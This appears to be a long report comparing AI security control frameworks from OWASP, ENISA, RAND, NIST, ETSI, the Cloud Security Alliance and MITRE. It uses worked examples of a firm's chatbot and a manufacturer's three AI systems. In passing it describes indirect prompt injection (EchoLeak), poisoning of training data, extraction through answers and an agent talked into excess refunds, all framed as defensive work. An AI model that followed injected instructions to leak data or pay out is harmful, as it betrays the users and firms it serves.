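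OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises treating the model like any other user and validating its responses. For EchoLeak, that would have meant a better link filter. A company that worked through only the top five risks would never get to it. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* recommends looking for such leaks where data leaves, and an ATLAS analysis would lead to the same place.

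The component scheme is the most useful for deciding who is responsible for a problem. Microsoft ran both Copilot's model and the application, so only Microsoft could repair the filter. Customers could at most limit what Copilot could read.

### What categories are good for

Categories help an organisation notice risks it has overlooked. Suppose the sixty-person firm plans its policy chatbot by going through the four parts of the SAIF map. It has chosen a reputable model and a secure server, but when it gets to data, it realises that every employee can edit the documents the chatbot will use to answer questions. The firm can then make one person responsible for each part, so that the IT department and whoever wrote the policies don't each assume the other is looking after the documents.

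Shared categories also let organisations compare incidents, provided they sort them the same way. Huwyler sorted 133 entries in the AI Incident Database, from May to November 2025, into nine categories, and every entry fit one. But 81 of them went into "misuse", a broad category that includes prompt injection, deepfakes and disinformation, which each require quite different controls. Huwyler doesn't report whether a second person would have sorted the incidents the same way.

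No category contains the likelihood or the cost of an event, and an organisation needs both to set priorities. A common estimate is

expected yearly loss = events per year × average loss per event

Two risks in the same category can have very different expected costs. For example, indirect prompt injection might make a chatbot that can read only public brochures give a silly answer twice a year, at a cost of €500 each time, or €1,000 a year. Through the same kind of attack, a chatbot that can read the payroll might leak salaries once in 20 years, at a cost of €200,000, or an average of €10,000 a year. The payroll leak therefore deserves ten times the budget, even though it happens less often.

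Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend how much risk to accept, because this depends too much on the application. Huwyler tries to address this by linking each category to types of loss, such as legal penalties and damage to reputation. An organisation can then see which amounts to estimate, but still has to find the numbers.

### Do crosswalks remove the overlap?

Because there are so many frameworks, a company may have to show the same protection to several customers and regulators under different names. A crosswalk is a table that matches the entries of one framework to those of another. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), released on 1 September, maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST and ISO standards and the EU AI Act. A developer can look up a vulnerability and find each framework's controls for it.

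An earlier version of the crosswalk does not seem to have removed overlap between its source lists. According to its documentation, OWASP's *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, that version had 41 vulnerabilities, the same number as its three source lists combined: ten for language model applications, ten for agents and 21 for data security.

10 + 10 + 21 = 41

OWASP had therefore combined the lists without merging any entries. The later total of 51 is consistent with adding a fourth list of ten in the same way.

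Entries on the three lists overlap. The documentation matches one stage of a security test, in which the tester injects instructions into an application's logic, to an entry on each list. A company with that one weakness could count it as three gaps, and one fix might appear to close all three. The project's file of cross-references between the lists records the overlap but doesn't remove it. The frameworks that the lists are mapped to also stay separate. The earlier version consisted of 67 mapping files, one for each pairing of a list with a framework.

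Recording the overlap can still save a company a lot of work. Once it has documented how it applies least privilege, it can reuse that evidence wherever a framework requires something similar, though it has to compare the wording each time. NIST warns that entries in its own mapping to ISO/IEC 27001 do not always match one to one, and this presumably applies at least as much to a crosswalk of 25 frameworks.

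Mappings also go out of date. The earlier crosswalk used the 2025 OWASP list, in which LLM06 was excessive agency, but in the 2026 edition LLM06 is unbounded consumption. An engineer who reads "LLM06" in an undated report might limit the model's resource use when the problem was its permissions. An appendix to the 2026 list maps the ten risks to nine frameworks and, according to Invicti, avoids this problem by stating each framework's version.

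The crosswalk's web application poses a different danger because it can give companies credit for controls they don't have. Users select the frameworks they implement, and the application shows their gaps, in 60 seconds according to OWASP. It can work this quickly because it starts from the user's own claim. A company whose ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers only its head office could select that standard and get credit for controls missing from its AI laboratory. Users can also upload results from security tools, which would give the score some evidence from the system itself.

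## How are controls divided into foundational and solution-specific layers?

Once an organisation knows which risks its AI system faces, it usually finds that it already has some of the controls it needs. Many frameworks therefore divide controls into layers. The foundational layer contains the controls an organisation needs for any IT system. Most of these can be set up once, so a company with three AI systems can use the same password policy and guarded server room for all of them. The solution-specific layer contains the controls that depend on the kind of AI, its use, and whether the organisation built the system or only runs it.

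Publishers disagree about where the foundational layer ends, and about whether to write it out or simply assume that the reader has it.

### Three places to draw the line

*Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, 2023), written for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes three layers. Layer I is ordinary security for everything around the AI system, including risk management, certification and compliance with EU law. Layer II covers problems specific to AI in any industry, such as poisoned training data. Layer III adds practices for a particular sector, since an energy company that monitors smart meters with AI faces different threats from a hospital.

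Polemi and Praça mainly recommend treating AI security as an addition to an organisation's existing practices. They divide IT infrastructure into six blocks, from physical equipment at the bottom to users at the top, with AI systems and other applications in the third. An attacker can reach the AI system through any of the other five blocks.

The framework is closer to a reading guide than a control catalogue. Layer I mostly refers readers to laws, standards and risk assessment methods. Layer II is broad and includes "social threats" such as bias, which many companies would not assign to their security team.

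RAND, a US research organisation, divides controls into two layers and lists the controls in each. Its *Baseline Security Controls* lists 36 controls for the design phase, sorted by whether they protect algorithms, computing power, data or "human talent". Most would apply equally to an ordinary IT system such as payroll, including multi-factor authentication for cloud data, training against social engineering, and cameras and access logs with 90 days' retention. A few are about AI, such as restricting who may start training a model.

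The second layer, in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, follows a system through design, development, deployment and operation. It mostly covers the same subjects again in more detail. Of its 15 families of controls, 11 appear in all four phases. RAND repeats them because the same safeguard requires different work at different times. For instance, access control might determine who can change the training data during development and who can query the model during operation.

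Some of the repetition in the first layer is less useful. The rule about who may start training appears in identical words under both computing power and human talent. A rule about security clearance is also repeated word for word, so the 36 baseline controls amount to fewer than 36 different measures.

RAND also ranks the controls within each phase by how much risk they might reduce. It takes threats from OWASP and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning and adds up their weights, so the score is roughly

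score of a control = sum of the weights of the threats it addresses

A control can get a high score by slightly reducing many threats, and nobody has to measure how well it works. RAND offers the ranking only as a starting point.

NIST's design is a set of overlays on its control catalogue, SP 800-53. NIST assumes that the organisation already has the moderate baseline, so the overlays cover only what AI adds.

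| | ENISA | RAND | NIST overlays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational layer | Layer I | Baseline controls, a few of them specific to AI | Moderate baseline of SP 800-53 |
| How the publisher presents it | Mostly as references to other documents | As a list of controls | As an assumption |
| What the rest depends on | AI in general, then the sector | Phase of the life cycle | Kind of AI, or the role of developer |

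These differences affect what a company means when it says it has finished the foundational layer. Checking data vendors for poisoning is part of RAND's baseline, but it fits Layer II of ENISA's scheme because poisoning is specific to AI. NIST's closest equivalent is SR-4, a provenance control that is a candidate for the first AI overlay.

NIST's Cyber AI Profile, the draft that applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI, uses "foundational" in yet another sense, as the name of priority level 3, after high (1) and moderate (2). A manager could easily misread it as "do this first". In April, NIST (2026) reported that commenters had found the scheme unclear.

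### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST started its overlay project in 2025. That September, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) explained in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* that the controls for AI systems will be largely similar to those for any other software, and that many organisations already know SP 800-53. An overlay can therefore concentrate on the differences.

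There are five use cases. Three concern organisations that use generative AI, predictive AI or a single AI agent. The fourth is a group of agents that coordinate their actions, and the fifth is for developers. NIST plans to cover them in four volumes, plus one on method:

| Planned volume | Subject |
|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and methodology |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
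| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI |
| IR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers |
| IR 8605D | Using AI agents, alone or in groups |

According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the developers' volume would connect SP 800-53 to NIST's existing guidance on secure software development and on the misuse of powerful models. ExecutiveGov reported that the August 2025 concept paper uses a company copilot that creates calendar entries as an example of an agent.

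NIST has got furthest with predictive AI. In January, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of the first two volumes, with sample controls for two business uses: analysing sensor data to predict when a company's equipment will fail, and screening job applicants' CVs. Both uses cover models on the company's own computers and in a supplier's cloud.

The full drafts are late. NIST first hoped to release one early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. The January outline gave a later target of April to June 2026 for the first two volumes. But that outline is still the newest overlay document on the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which NIST last updated on 20 October. NIST planned to finish the whole series in 2027, "pending available resources". For now, a company can borrow ideas from the outline, but there is no finished overlay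 to follow.

The page's title dates from October, when NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). An executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST did not change its older documents, so anyone looking for the project's publications has to search for both names. The five use cases are the same as before.

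### How NIST gets from an attack to a control

To develop an overlay, NIST first finds controls in SP 800-53 that could prevent or limit the attacks in its taxonomy (Vassilev et al.). It then identifies which of those controls are in the moderate baseline, and so presumably already in place. Finally, it tailors the controls to the use case by suggesting values for the blanks in their text, changing their wording or adding explanations.

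For extraction through queries, for example, a matching control is SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration, which is about stopping information from leaving a system. It isn't in the moderate baseline, so NIST has to add it. NIST tailors it by explaining that information can leave through the model's answers as well as through a stolen file.

One might expect NIST to drop every control that the baseline already covers. It doesn't. An organisation may have least privilege in place for its staff and never have thought about what a training program can access, so NIST keeps some baseline controls and explains how they apply to AI. If A is the set of controls that match an attack, B is the moderate baseline, and T is the part of the baseline that needs an explanation for AI, then

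overlay = (A without B) + T

In the January outline, A without B has six controls and T has five, which makes eleven.

NIST also assumes that the organisation already applies base controls to the underlying IT system, so an overlay can include an enhancement without its base control. For example, the sample includes SC-7(10) without SC-7, the general control for protecting a network's boundaries.

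The organisation then identifies its use case, assesses the risks, selects and tailors controls, and compares them with the controls it already has. For example, Pillitteri and Vassilev list eleven possible controls for the risk that someone corrupts a generative model, from least privilege to supply chain processes. The organisation checks whether its existing version of each control deals with the AI risk. Pillitteri and Vassilev also point out that not every control applies to every component. Encryption might protect a file server but not the place where engineers keep copies of the model.

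In September 2025, the method required only a working security programme with controls chosen to manage the organisation's risks. By January, the slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) also listed the moderate baseline as an assumption. This made the foundational layer much more definite, and made it easier for an organisation to find that it lacks that layer.

### The eleven sample controls

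The eleven samples are all for predictive AI, and all come from the existing catalogue:

| Control | In moderate baseline? | What NIST's new text adds |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, Least Privilege | Yes | Give training, the running model and monitoring separate identities |
| CM-2, Baseline Configuration | Yes | Record machine learning libraries, model settings and data pipelines |
| CM-4, Impact Analyses | Yes | Check how even minor configuration changes affect the model's behaviour |
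| RA-5, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning | Yes | Scan again after significant changes to the model or pipeline |
| SI-4(2), Automated Real-Time Analysis | Yes | Watch for poisoning, evasion and attempts to extract information |
| SA-11(2), Threat Modeling | No | Track weaknesses in the model, the data sets and the tools |
| SA-15(1), Quality Metrics | No | Deploy a model only if it meets the organisation's own measures |
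| SA-15(8), Reuse of Threat Information | No | Apply lessons from earlier predictive systems |
| SC-5(3), Denial-of-Service Detection | No | Watch for uncontrolled queries and for retraining that overloads the system |
| SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration | No | Test whether an attacker can draw out information about the model or its data |
| SI-3(8), Detect Unauthorized Commands | No | Check incoming data for system commands |

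NIST's template allows changes to a control's requirement, the values that fill its blanks, and its explanatory discussion. NIST adds discussion to all eleven controls, suggests a value only for RA-5, and rewords none of the requirements. An organisation that already meets the wording of AC-6 could therefore read the overlay and still meet it without changing anything. The value of the additions depends on whether the explanations change what people do.

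For AC-6, the least-privilege control, NIST suggests "unique, non-shared identities" for the software that trains the model, the inference service (which runs the trained model to get answers) and the monitoring tools. If a company runs all three under one account, an attacker who takes over the inference service, which outsiders can reach, can also rewrite the training data and switch off the monitoring. With separate accounts, the attacker gets only the access that the inference service needs. A competent engineer could work this out from the control's 2020 wording but might miss it when in a hurry.

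RA-5 requires an organisation to scan for vulnerabilities at a frequency it chooses. NIST suggests scanning when the system goes live, "after significant AI model or pipeline changes", and otherwise at "organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment", which again leaves the interval to the organisation. The advice to scan after significant changes is more useful, though a company that retrains its model every night still has to decide which changes are significant. Scanning can detect a known flaw in a machine learning library but not a backdoor in the weights.

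The explanation for SC-7(10) changes the practical meaning of the control the most. A conventional exfiltration test might check whether someone can copy a large file to an outside server. NIST extends the control to "information that can be used to engineer data privacy attacks", which an attacker can collect from the model's normal answers. It also suggests testing whether an attacker could first plant data in the model to make extraction easier. Checking for these attacks would require a new kind of test, but NIST doesn't describe how to run one or how much leakage would count as a failure.

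The text for SI-4(2) has a similar gap. NIST writes that automated methods identify attempts at poisoning and evasion, but these attacks are hard to detect because a poisoned record or an altered image can look normal to an automated check. NIST names what to look for but doesn't explain how the monitoring software should tell an attack from ordinary data.

In the text for SI-3(8), NIST compares checking for system commands with detecting SQL injection. The comparison is reasonable for a model that reads temperatures, because a command doesn't fit the fixed format of a temperature. Carrying it over to the volume on generative AI would be a mistake. David C of the UK National Cyber Security Centre warned against making this comparison for language models.

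The sample is unfinished in other ways. NIST links SC-5(3), a control against denial of service, to a single attack in the taxonomy, but lists that same attack among the privacy attacks under SC-7(10). The mapping probably needs review. NIST may also add 48 more controls and enhancements, for a total of 59. They range from penetration testing and input validation to automatic voltage controls for power supplies. One is differential privacy, a way of adding random noise so that no individual's record noticeably affects the result. NIST has also asked whether it should write controls that aren't in SP 800-53.

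### A manufacturer with three AI systems

Suppose a pump manufacturer uses three AI systems. The first is a failure-prediction model, trained by the company itself, that uses vibration and temperature data to order repairs before factory machines break down. The second is a document assistant, built on a supplier's language model, that answers employees' questions about manuals and contracts. The third is an AI agent that reads customers' complaints and issues refunds.

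Ten foundational controls serve all three systems:

- individual accounts with multi-factor authentication
- least privilege, with a regular review of who has access to what
- prompt software updates and vulnerability scans
- a network divided into separate zones
- encryption of stored data
- logs, and someone who looks at them
- backups that the company has tested
- checks on suppliers
- security training for staff
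- a plan for responding to incidents

Each system also needs some controls of its own. The controls for the failure-prediction model follow NIST's outline fairly closely. NIST hasn't yet published sample controls for the agent volume, and its examples for generative AI cover only one risk, so the other two rows are extrapolated from the attacks these systems face.

| System | What could go wrong | Solution-specific controls |
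|---|---|---|
| Failure-prediction model | False maintenance records teach it to ignore a failing machine | Spot checks of new training records; a minimum accuracy before a new version goes live; fixed inspection dates in case the model fails |
| Document assistant | Hidden instructions in a supplier's document make it leak a contract | Retrieval only of documents that the person asking may open; separation of outside documents from confidential ones; a filter for links and images in answers |
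| Refund agent | A customer's message talks it into paying out too much | An identity that can issue refunds and do nothing else; an amount above which a person must approve; a log that connects each refund to the complaint behind it |

The layers save the company work. If it designed and documented everything separately for each system, it would have 39 entries, against 19 with a shared layer:

3 × 10 + 9 = 39

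10 + 9 = 19

This slightly exaggerates the saving, because the company must still check that each shared control covers each new system. For example, the logs may record who opened a document but not what an employee asked the assistant, which an investigator would want to see after a leak.

The failure-prediction model shows why knowing that a system is "predictive AI" isn't enough to choose the second layer of controls. In NIST's version of this use case, the company keeps updating the model with records of the maintenance its machines needed. If a contractor routinely marks worn bearings as sound, out of malice or to finish early, each update trains the model to treat the vibration of a worn bearing as harmless. Access control doesn't prevent this, because the contractor is supposed to enter these records. Checking a sample of them against a second inspection would help catch the false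 entries.

Extraction matters less for this model because vibration data contains no personal information, although a competitor might learn something about the factory from it. NIST's other predictive use, screening CVs, involves personal data from strangers, so the candidate controls on consent, differential privacy and the use of personal data in training become important. Both uses belong in the same overlay, but the organisation would select quite different parts of it for each.

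The location of the model and the source of its data also matter. Pillitteri and Vassilev divide the generative use case by whether the organisation or a third party hosts the model, and by whether the model retrieves the organisation's own documents, web pages or a mixture. That gives six versions:

2 hosts × 3 kinds of source = 6

A mixture is the most dangerous choice for the manufacturer because it can put a stranger's text and a confidential contract in the same prompt. This made EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, possible. The manufacturer has to protect the weights if it hosts the model itself, while using a supplier means relying on answers about the training data that it can't check on its own.

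Comparing new requirements with existing controls is most useful where a system makes copies. The manufacturer may have applied least privilege to its contracts folder, but retrieval software often copies passages from such folders into a searchable index. Unless someone transfers the folder's permissions to the index, every employee can ask the assistant about every contract.

The refund agent also depends on least privilege, and the limit on refunds caps the loss from a single mistake.

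### What if the organisation doesn't have the baseline?

Now suppose the manufacturer grew quickly and never adopted the moderate baseline. Its administrators share one password and it has never tested its backups. The IT manager finds NIST's outline and applies everything in it, including all 48 further candidates.

The company would still have large gaps. The 59 controls come from 11 of the catalogue's 20 families, which don't include identification and authentication, awareness and training, contingency planning or incident response. Someone who used the outline as a complete checklist would therefore find no entry for multi-factor authentication, backups or an incident response plan.

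An attacker who tricked one administrator into revealing the shared password could copy the failure-prediction model's files directly, even if the company had carefully tested the model's answers for leaks. This would be easier than extracting information through those answers. ANSSI and its partner agencies put this sort of attack first among their main risk scenarios.

NIST intends the overlays for use alongside an existing security programme and describes them as an optional starting point from which organisations can borrow as much or as little as they like. This flexibility is a problem for a company without the baseline controls. A small firm that has just bought a chatbot is more likely to search for AI security controls than for SP 800-53, so it will find the document that leaves out the basics.

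The explanations are also less useful without the baseline. For RA-5, NIST advises organisations to extend their existing scanning processes and tools to machine learning software, which a company without such tools cannot do. For SI-4(2), NIST assumes that monitoring tools already analyse all IT activity, and for SC-5(3), it assumes that IT services already protect the system against denial of service.

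Having some baseline isn't always enough. A company that rated its systems as low-impact would start from the low baseline, which doesn't contain AC-6. The overlay would add AC-6 but not AC-6(7), the regular review of privileges, which belongs to the moderate baseline and isn't among the 59. Without that review, the company might not notice when an employee changed jobs and kept access to the training data.

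NIST's assumption that the AI system is moderate-impact can also be too low. If the manufacturer's model monitored a tank of toxic gas, a missed failure could kill people, and the company should start from the high baseline. NIST also has a separate overlay for industrial control systems, such as factory equipment, which could conflict with the AI overlay in practice. For example, a vulnerability scan that is harmless on an office network can disrupt an old machine controller, so the company would have to decide how to apply RA-5 on the factory floor.

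A company may also believe it has the baseline when its controls don't cover the computers that train its models. The baseline would still appear complete in the company's documents, and only a check of the actual settings would reveal the problem.

At the January workshop, NIST asked whether the moderate baseline matches the risks of AI systems, where it might miss new ones, and what else could serve as a starting point. It promised in the outline to revisit the baseline in response to comments, but has not published a replacement on the project page.

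According to NIST's *Overlay Overview*, an overlay may instead be a full set of controls that doesn't depend on any baseline. A small company could then work from one document, but federal agencies and other organisations that already use SP 800-53 would have to pick out the few additions from a long list of familiar controls. NIST would also have to revise each overlay whenever the baseline changed.

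RAND's design comes closer to this. Its baseline includes multi-factor authentication, staff training and backups that nobody can alter, so the pump manufacturer would at least come across those subjects. Some other entries, such as biometric entry systems and security clearances, would be excessive for a company of this size. RAND's list also doesn't replace SP 800-53's process for rating systems and choosing controls.

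NIST could fix this more easily with its existing template. Every control in the outline has an "Assumptions" field that describes what should be in place beforehand, such as malicious code protection or company-wide monitoring. NIST could collect these entries on one page at the front of each volume and add the basics that no entry mentions, above all authentication and backups. The manufacturer's IT manager would then see on the first page that the shared password must be eliminated before anyone tests the model for leaks.

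## How much of an AI control catalogue is new?

NIST left the requirements of its eleven sample controls unchanged and only explained how they apply to AI. Other publishers have written whole catalogues of controls for AI systems. A company that already follows SP 800-53 or ISO/IEC 27001 has to work out how much of such a catalogue it already meets.

*Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (Pötsch, 2024) distinguishes between existing controls that already deal with AI risks, supplements to existing controls, and new controls. These categories can also sort a catalogue if there is a clear rule for borderline cases.

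### Sorting a European standard

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), usually cited as EN 304 223, is the European standard developed from the UK code of practice. It has 13 principles in five life-cycle phases: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The principles contain 72 numbered provisions, 51 main ones and 21 that add detail. ETSI says the standard combines existing good practice with "novel measures" but doesn't mark which provisions are new.

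Suppose a company already secures its ordinary software well and then builds an AI system. A provision is *restated* if the company only has to treat the AI system like its other software. It is *extended* if the company has to apply a familiar control to something specific to AI, such as model weights, a prompt or a poisoning attack. It is *new* if it requires a kind of work that no familiar control requires. The words "AI system" and "model" aren't enough to make a provision specific to AI, because ETSI uses them for any product the standard covers.

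| Group | Provisions | Share | Worded with "shall" | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restated | 38 | 53% | 26 | Publish a vulnerability disclosure policy; provide security updates; log users' actions |
| Extended | 26 | 36% | 21 | Keep an inventory that includes models and prompts; release hashes of model components |
| New | 8 | 11% | 2 | Record where public training data came from; test whether answers reveal training data |

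A vulnerability disclosure policy tells outsiders how to report a flaw. A company that has one for its website can add the AI product to it in an afternoon. The five provisions on deployment also restate ordinary IT security. They include telling users how the company will use their data and helping them during an incident.

Most companies already list their computers and software, but an inventory for AI takes more thought. ETSI requires an inventory of assets and the connections between them. That provision doesn't define "asset", but elsewhere ETSI mentions "AI specific assets" and requires an audit trail that covers models, datasets and prompts. Someone therefore has to decide that a system prompt is an asset, with an owner and a version number. This is worth doing because changing one sentence of a system prompt can alter a chatbot's behaviour as much as changing its code, and the new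 sentence may have had no review.

Other extended provisions adapt familiar measures to AI. Companies already limit how many requests a customer can send to a service, mainly to prevent overload. ETSI also intends the limit to hinder attackers trying to reverse engineer the model. Companies already switch off functions they don't need, and ETSI extends this to models, so a model's ability to process images would be switched off if the product only uses text.

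Three of the eight new provisions concern human oversight. Under these, designers should make it possible for people to oversee the system and easy for them to assess its outputs, and a company that relies on oversight to reduce a risk must build technical measures to support that oversight. Security standards for payroll software have no real equivalent, since payroll software follows rules that a programmer wrote.

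Two more provisions concern public training data. Developers must document how they obtained the data, where it came from and how the model uses it. The record should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time they obtained the data. ETSI's reason is that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". If a researcher reports that someone poisoned a web page for two days in March, a developer with these records can check whether it collected the page on either day. But the records don't prevent poisoning or help remove its effect from the model's weights.

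Two more provisions recommend that developers test whether a model's outputs let users reconstruct private training data or parts of the model, or give them unintended influence over the system. The last new provision recommends monitoring an AI system's internal states where this could help with security. ETSI doesn't specify which states to monitor or what would count as a warning sign.

Only two of the eight new provisions contain a "shall", which marks a requirement, compared with 47 of the other 64. The new provisions are therefore mostly advice, perhaps because the methods are immature. For example, it would be hard to require a company to pass a leakage test when there is no agreed way to run one.

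More than half of the extended provisions and half of the new ones belong to the development phase, when a company handles training data and model weights. Developers therefore face more unfamiliar work than companies that only deploy a finished product, although system operators share some of the development duties.

### How firm are these counts?

A broader reading of SP 800-53 would leave only four new provisions. Its control on provenance, SR-4, could be read to cover the two provisions on training data records. NIST already places leakage through a model's answers under SC-7(10), its control against exfiltration, and general system monitoring could include a model's internal states.

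One could also argue for a higher number. ETSI requires developers and system operators to design AI systems that withstand adversarial attacks. This provision counts as extended because designing software to resist attack is ordinary practice, but the techniques for AI are quite different. Moving it and four similar provisions to the new group would bring that group to 13. The four cover checking training data, re-running evaluations on other people's models, and watching for changes in a model's outputs and performance.

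The line between restated and extended controls is even less clear. For instance, ETSI requires a company to document the AI security risks before deciding to create a system. This counts as restated because a careful company would document the risks of any planned system, but it may never have considered the AI risks before.

The counts also weight every provision equally. Making a model withstand adversarial inputs is an open research problem and publishing a disclosure policy is a small administrative task, but each counts as one of the 72 provisions.

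The 38 restated provisions don't provide a foundation of ordinary IT security either. None of ETSI's provisions mentions multi-factor authentication, encryption or locks on the server room. ETSI lists ISO/IEC 27001 as useful reading but doesn't require anyone to apply it.

### A catalogue with 247 controls

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, released version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix in June 2026. It has 247 controls in 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). Most have familiar names, such as human resources, datacenter security, and logging and monitoring. The exception is Model Security, which has 13 controls on subjects such as protecting weights and preventing model poisoning.

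The matrix contains all of the Alliance's ordinary catalogue for cloud services, according to Bregkou. That catalogue has 207 controls in 17 domains, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *The CSA Cloud Controls Matrix v4.1* reports. The number of additions for AI is therefore

247 − 207 = 40

or 16% of the matrix. Thirteen of these are the Model Security controls and the other 27 are spread over the older domains. The remaining 84% is close to general IT security, because the Alliance deliberately modelled the cloud catalogue on frameworks that aren't about the cloud, as it explains in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Introductory Guidance to CCM*.

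Some of the additions are not specific to AI. Version 1 of the matrix had 243 controls and the cloud catalogue of the time had 197, a difference of 46. The difference then shrank to 40 even though the AI matrix grew. The most likely explanation is that the Alliance moved some controls it first wrote for AI into the ordinary cloud catalogue. One of these may be the bill of materials for a service, which lists its components and is just as useful without AI.

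The guidance that comes with the controls depends on the reader's place in the supply chain. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) defines five roles:

| Role | What it does |
|---|---|
| Model provider | Develops, trains and distributes models |
| Orchestrated service provider | Runs platforms that connect models to a company's systems |
| Application provider | Builds applications for end users |
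| AI customer | Uses AI services or applications |
| Cloud service provider | Supplies the underlying infrastructure |

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) has guidance for all providers and separate guidance for model providers under each control. Separate guidance could make an ordinary control more useful. A control on access to training data, for example, means something different to a company that trains a model than to one that rents it. The first five controls concern audits, and for three of them the model-provider guidance just repeats the general guidance. For one of the other two, it tells model providers to focus their assessments on training data quality, bias, robustness and ethical compliance.

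### What the published gap counts mean

Bregkou also compares the matrix with five other frameworks. They include AIC4, a catalogue for AI cloud services from the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security; ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard for AI; and AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents.

| Framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4 | 210 | 34 | 3 |
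| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1 | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile | 18 | 119 | 110 |

Every row adds up to 247, so the columns count the matrix's own controls. "No gap" means the other framework covers a control, and "full gap" means it contains nothing comparable. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to EU AI Act Mapping* (2025) confirms that reviewers looked for each of the matrix's controls in the Act. The table therefore doesn't show what the matrix lacks.

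Many of the 110 full gaps in the last row are ordinary security controls rather than new AI controls, because NIST's AI framework leaves subjects such as datacenter security and key management to other documents, including SP 800-53. Of the 104 full gaps for AIUC-1, 97 are controls on matters like physical security and staff, which the standard deliberately leaves to general security standards. Bregkou describes the other seven as genuine AI-specific additions, but even these include testing an incident response plan and keeping a bill of materials.

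The row for ISO/IEC 42001 may include some coverage that comes from ordinary IT security standards. It shows the standard covering all but five controls at least in part, which seems unlikely for a standard about managing AI, since the catalogue includes surveillance cameras and cable protection. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to ISO 42001 Mapping* (2025) describes a draft comparison with ISO/IEC 42001 "complemented by ISO 27001 and 27002", the general security standards. Reavis (2025), in *Announcing the AI Controls Matrix and ISO/IEC 42001 Mapping*, writes that the finished version of August 2025 refers to those two standards where they may close partial gaps.

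### Comparing the matrix with SP 800-53

Comparing the matrix with a general catalogue is a better way to find out what it adds to IT security. For each of the 243 controls in version 1, Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* estimates how much SP 800-53 covers. Open Security Architecture's *CSA Cloud Controls Matrix v4* does the same for the ordinary cloud catalogue, which provides a baseline for comparison.

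| Estimated coverage by SP 800-53 | AI matrix, version 1 | Cloud matrix, version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 85–100% | 37 | 71 |
| 65–84% | 161 | 108 |
| 40–64% | 43 | 18 |
| Below 40% | 2 | 0 |
| Total controls | 243 | 197 |
| Average coverage | 74.4% | 77.8% |

On average, SP 800-53 falls 25.6 percentage points short of the AI matrix. But it also falls 22.2 points short of the cloud matrix, which isn't about AI, so most of the shortfall probably comes from the differences you would find between any two catalogues. SP 800-53 has weak coverage of only two of the AI matrix's controls.

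These percentages are expert estimates, and Open Security Architecture recommends that qualified assessors check them before anyone uses them in an audit. They don't mean that an organisation with SP 800-53 would stop 74.4% of attacks. They also assume that an organisation has the whole NIST catalogue in place, while most have only a baseline from it.

The analysts seem to have expected more of a control once it was part of an AI catalogue. The number of controls in the top band fell from 71 to 37, although the AI matrix builds on the cloud matrix. If it contains all 197 cloud controls, at least 34 of them dropped out of the top band without becoming different controls. A possible reason appears in the comments, where the supposed gap for clock synchronisation is that the AI matrix extends it to the clocks in training clusters, and the supposed gap for the clear-desk rule for employees is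 the security of AI workstations.

In at least one case, the stated gap has little basis in the control's text. The analysts comment that the matrix's control on independent assessments emphasises model validation and bias audits. But the control in version 1.1 reads "Conduct independent audit and assurance assessments according to relevant standards at least annually", and does not mention AI.

The scores behind the 74.4% average are least reliable for the controls specific to AI, which matter most for judging how much of the catalogue is new. For many of these controls, the analysts' comment is about a different subject from the title. They discuss synthetic data under data poisoning, risk scores under secure model formats, and how to monitor a running model under source code management. It isn't clear which text they scored.

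### SAFE-AI and the German comparison

*SAFE-AI*, a MITRE framework (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), argues that current approaches don't comprehensively address the risks of AI systems, but all the controls it recommends come from the SP 800-53 catalogue. It marks 100 of the catalogue's nearly 1,200 controls and enhancements as potentially affected by AI, and supplies questions that assessors can ask about those 100.

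The catalogue applies the controls separately to four parts of a system: the environment, the AI platform, the model and the data. For example, AC-6, Least Privilege, appears under all four as protection against the loss of a model. An assessor might have to ask who can administer the servers, who can change the software that runs the model, who can overwrite the weights and who can delete the training data. A company that had checked only who can administer the servers could have AC-6 in place there and still lose its model through one of the other parts.

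The most useful part of SAFE-AI is a column on residual risk, where Kressel and colleagues describe what could still go wrong after an organisation has applied the controls:

| Threat | Some of the controls | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the power supply | Emergency power (PE-11) | Little, with proper planning |
| Physical break-in | Tamper resistance (SR-9) | The same as for a system without AI |
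| Data poisoning | Input validation (SI-10), monitoring (SI-4) | The data used as a reference for checks may be incomplete or unrepresentative |
| Indirect prompt injection | Input validation (SI-10), least privilege (AC-6) | Instructions can come from any uncontrolled source, and the model may respond in unforeseen ways |

Every threat in the table has at least one existing control, but the controls protect the power supply much better than they protect against prompt injection. A count of covered threats would not show this difference. Kressel and colleagues describe the residual risks only in words and do not estimate their likelihood.

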